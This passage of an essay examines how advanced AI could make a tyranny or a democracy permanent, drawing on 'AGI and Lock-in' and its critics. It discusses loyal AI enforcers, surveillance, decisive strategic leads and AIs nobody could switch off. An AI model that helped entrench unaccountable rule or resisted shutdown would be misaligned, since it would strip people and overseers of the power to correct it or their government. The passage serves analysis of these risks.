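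According to Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan's chapter also raises the worry that a regime might defend itself with genetic tests instead of searching for sceptical thoughts. Current tests predict too little about character for this to work well. Longer lives would help a dictator more, though perhaps less than Caplan's emphasis on succession suggests. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

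Most dictators lose power before old age can remove them. But Stalin, Mao and Kim Il-Sung all died in office, so the average dictator may be a poor guide to the most secure ones. To see why security matters, suppose a ruler has a 3% chance each year of dying from age-related causes, plus some yearly chance of losing power in other ways.

| Yearly chance of losing power | Average rule with ageing | Average rule without ageing |
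|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 years | 10 years |
| 1% | 25 years | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 32 years | 1,000 years |

A cure for ageing would keep a ruler in power far longer if machines already protected him from coups and revolts. It would barely help a ruler who was likely to lose power anyway, so the danger comes from having both technologies at once.

### Keeping a regime's goals the same

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could remove the need for a successor. They think that once AIs can do any job at least as well and as cheaply as a human, it will be technically feasible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They do not claim that anyone is likely to build one.

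The institution would first have to preserve its goals exactly. Written rules leave a lot out, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a new technology. A ruler could instead store an AI that knows his wishes in great detail and start a fresh copy whenever a new question arises. Digital storage can keep such a mind unchanged almost indefinitely. Suppose each stored copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted before the next check, and the system restores the version found in most copies. With three copies, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000. With nine, it is wrong about once in 80 million. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep copies in many places to protect them from local disasters.

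AIs would then have to carry out the goals faithfully. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI has the values its makers intended, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that a ruler would only need to solve an easier version of this problem. AIs of roughly human ability would be enough. They could be slow and expensive to check, because a ruler without competitors would not need the best AI available. Their values would only have to be close to the ruler's, and might be closer than a human heir's.

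Even loyal AIs might change as they learned about the world. The institution could often reset them to an earlier state, have less experienced copies supervise the others, and put important decisions to several copies that had heard the arguments in different orders. Majority votes would filter out random changes in individual copies, but not changes that most copies shared. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its AIs away from troubling ideas, and in the extreme case stop all progress in philosophy and technology. A state that did this would fall behind any rival that kept learning, so only a regime without rivals could use this method, which is the most reliable way to prevent change.

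They are less certain of this part of their case than of the part about storing information. But they know of no convincing reason why complete stability should be impossible, and they are most confident about stability in a society that stays on Earth and is willing to stagnate.

### Removing what ended past regimes

The same paper goes through the main reasons why past governments did not last.

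| Source of change | Past example | How a ruler with advanced AI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Germany lost the Second World War | Unite the world under one government |
| Ageing and death | China began to open its economy after Mao died | Cure ageing, or pass control to AIs |
| Social and technological change | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Grow so dominant that no new idea or invention could give opponents the upper hand |
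| Internal revolt | Soldiers refuse to defend a government | Replace them with loyal AIs and watch everyone else |

Watching everyone would be expensive at first. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022, so one full-time AI guard for each person would have cost nearly $88,000 per person a year. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the yearly cost per person would be about $2,400 after 20 years. A dominant ruler might need much less surveillance, just enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping into space.

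A regime could become permanent in stages, first making itself secure for a few decades, then using that time to make itself secure for a few centuries. It would still have to be far more stable than autocracies have been. Klimm estimates that about 1% of them end each year. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need an annual risk of ending of about 0.07%, and to last a million years, about one in 1.4 million. Past dictatorships are therefore weak evidence about whether such a regime is possible, because it would have to be unlike any of them.

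### The need for a dominant institution

All of this assumes what Finnveden and colleagues call a dominant institution, one that has uncontested military and economic power, can make as many loyal AIs as it wants, and tries to stay in control. Goldstein and Salib reply that no such institution has ever existed. They think lock-in depends mainly on how institutions behave, which the technical argument leaves out. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist to stop anyone from becoming so dominant.

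One suggested route to permanent rule is for the world's main powers to agree to build AIs that enforce a permanent compromise among them. Goldstein and Salib question why the powers would want this. Groups that disagree can already bind themselves with contracts, laws and treaties, which vary in how strict they are and how long they last, and few people want a deal they can never renegotiate. This objection is good while these alternatives work, but weaker if governments come to fear that a rival will soon be able to break any ordinary treaty.

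Early leads also tend to disappear, as Goldstein and Salib observe of markets. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once dominated their industries, but neither does today. However, the American government broke up Standard Oil, and there is no higher authority that could break up a dominant state.

Their reply is least convincing if one actor gets far ahead very quickly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the first to build a superintelligent AI might use force or threats to stop every other AI programme, which would make its lead permanent. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a country or company with a temporary lead could also secure its position without force, by buying up rare minerals, chip materials or sites for power stations before others realised how valuable they were.

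A short lead matters more when economies grow faster. Suppose two countries are equal except that one is six months ahead. If output grows by 3% a year, the leader's economy is only 1.5% larger. If AI makes output double every year, the leader's economy is 41% larger, and if output doubles every month, it is 64 times as large. Companies and countries have lost early leads before, but economies were growing slowly, so others had years to catch up.

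*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if the United States were clearly pulling ahead, China might use force to stop it while it still could. Even a country that was far behind could threaten terrible damage with nuclear weapons, unless the leading country found a way to disable them. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use that advantage to stop the Soviet nuclear programme. This is mildly reassuring, though it may show only that American leaders at the time were unwilling to start another war.

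*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself prove permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it must explain why attempts at correction would fail. They could fail if a government gained its lead suddenly. A government that gained overwhelming power in six months might do so between two elections, before courts had heard a case or other states had agreed on a response. If the change took 20 years, voters, judges and foreign governments would have many chances to act, and Goldstein and Salib would probably be right.

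A lead held by democracies would be safer, but not in every respect. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Amodei's suggestion that democracies might turn superior AI into "a durable advantage" over autocracies. They could use that advantage to protect themselves from conquest, but if a single democracy used it to rule the world, most of humanity would live under a government that it could not vote out. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so an American government that dominated the world would be an autocracy for the other 96%.

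### How many steps permanent tyranny needs

80,000 Hours roughly estimates a 25% chance that technology will make entrenchment possible in the next century, a 25% chance that someone will then try it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 0.3%. If the risk stayed the same for ten centuries, the total would be about 3%. That is close to Caplan's 5%, although the two estimates measure slightly different things.

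The last number is the most doubtful. 80,000 Hours sets it low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. If a sudden lead made resistance useless and raised the chance of success to 50%, the overall probability would be about 3% in a century. The steps are also connected, because a ruler is more likely to try when he expects to succeed.

A dictator might instead entrench himself in one large country. He could buy, copy or steal the technology rather than invent it. Nuclear weapons could deter foreign states from invading, and loyal machines could keep foreign ideas from causing a revolt. This seems more likely than a world tyranny because he would not have to take over the rest of the world, which is the hardest step. It would be a disaster for the people who lived there, and several such countries could permanently reduce the share of democracies, as the calculation with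 two kinds of regime showed. But people elsewhere would remain free, and their continued progress might one day threaten the dictator in ways he could not foresee.

### Making democracy permanent

The tools that could preserve a tyranny could also preserve a democracy. Finnveden and colleagues include democratic decision-making among the goals an institution could maintain. They say it might be good to have an institution that resists all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. AIs could prevent coups and revolutions while letting citizens change the government, or even the political system, by voting.

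A democracy that voters can always abolish remains at risk of permanent rule. Suppose it holds an election every four years, each with a one in a thousand chance that voters give someone power they can never take back. The chance that this happens at least once is about 22% over a thousand years and 92% over ten thousand. Finnveden and colleagues likewise point out that if a society ever became permanently safe from such outcomes, it would already have made at least some part of itself stable.

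A constitution can slow voters down, for example by requiring them to make the same decision at three elections in a row. This would protect people from decisions made in a brief panic, but it would help less against a government that won the first vote and then used its power to influence the next two. Germany's constitution goes further and forbids politicians from abolishing its basic democratic principles by amendment. Under its last article, however, it will lapse if the German people freely adopt another constitution.

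A permanent democracy would need some rules that voters could not change, and each generation tends to be wrong about which rules those should be. If Americans had locked in their idea of democracy in 1800, women and slaves might never have gained the vote. Locking in a version today would mean deciding whether AIs could ever vote, what counts as a fair election and perhaps how far parents may enhance their children. People know too little to settle these questions permanently.

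Someone would also have to interpret the permanent rules, which raises the same problem as an AI army loyal to the spirit of democracy. AI guardians whom nobody could dismiss would be rulers, however faithfully they protected elections. If citizens could dismiss them, a future majority might do so to end democracy. Designers can narrow the guardians' powers, but they still have to choose whether citizens can dismiss them.

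The most defensible thing to make permanent is people's ability to change their minds. A narrow rule might require that elections continue, that nobody be punished for criticism, and that no decision take away later voters' power to reverse it. The rule itself would be closed to debate, but unlike a permanent ideology, it would leave nearly everything else open, including taxes, borders, who may vote and how parliaments work. Someone would still have to guard it. A country could adopt it without the rest of the world doing so, and its citizens could then learn from examples abroad.

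### Who would guard a long reflection

It would be hard to keep every option open during the long reflection, a proposed pause in which humanity would decide what future it wants. MacAskill has suggested that the pause could justifiably last many centuries. During that time, someone would have to stop every country and company from taking irreversible steps, such as claiming distant star systems or building an AI that nobody could switch off. Goldstein and Salib wonder whether this would require bans on settling space and developing AI. If it did, the body enforcing the bans would need power over every state on Earth, and it might become dominant enough to end the reflection and impose its own answer.

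Even a small yearly chance that a faction permanently captures the body overseeing a long reflection would add up over the centuries. A long reflection therefore makes sense only if the wisdom people gain from another century is worth the extra danger. The people in charge would also have a reason to keep saying that humanity needed more time, because the delay would keep them in power.

Ending the reflection would be just as difficult. If a majority could declare the matter settled, it could lock in its values over everyone else's objections. Requiring everyone to agree might mean the reflection never ended, which would itself be a kind of lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues describe a more gradual path, in which people first make society secure and then become more confident about their values over hundreds of years, so there might never be a single moment of decision. They note that a small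 group in power could follow the same path. People might find it hard to tell whether their own society had grown wiser or had just stopped hearing from those who disagreed.

A more modest version would let growth and politics continue. States could agree on a short list of actions that nobody may take without very broad consent, and inspect one another for compliance, much as they do under some arms treaties. Countries would go on trading, arguing and trying out different systems. Inspectors would miss some violations, and a government that expected to win a decisive lead might refuse to sign. But no single body would have to rule the world, and people living under a bad system could still see a better one abroad.
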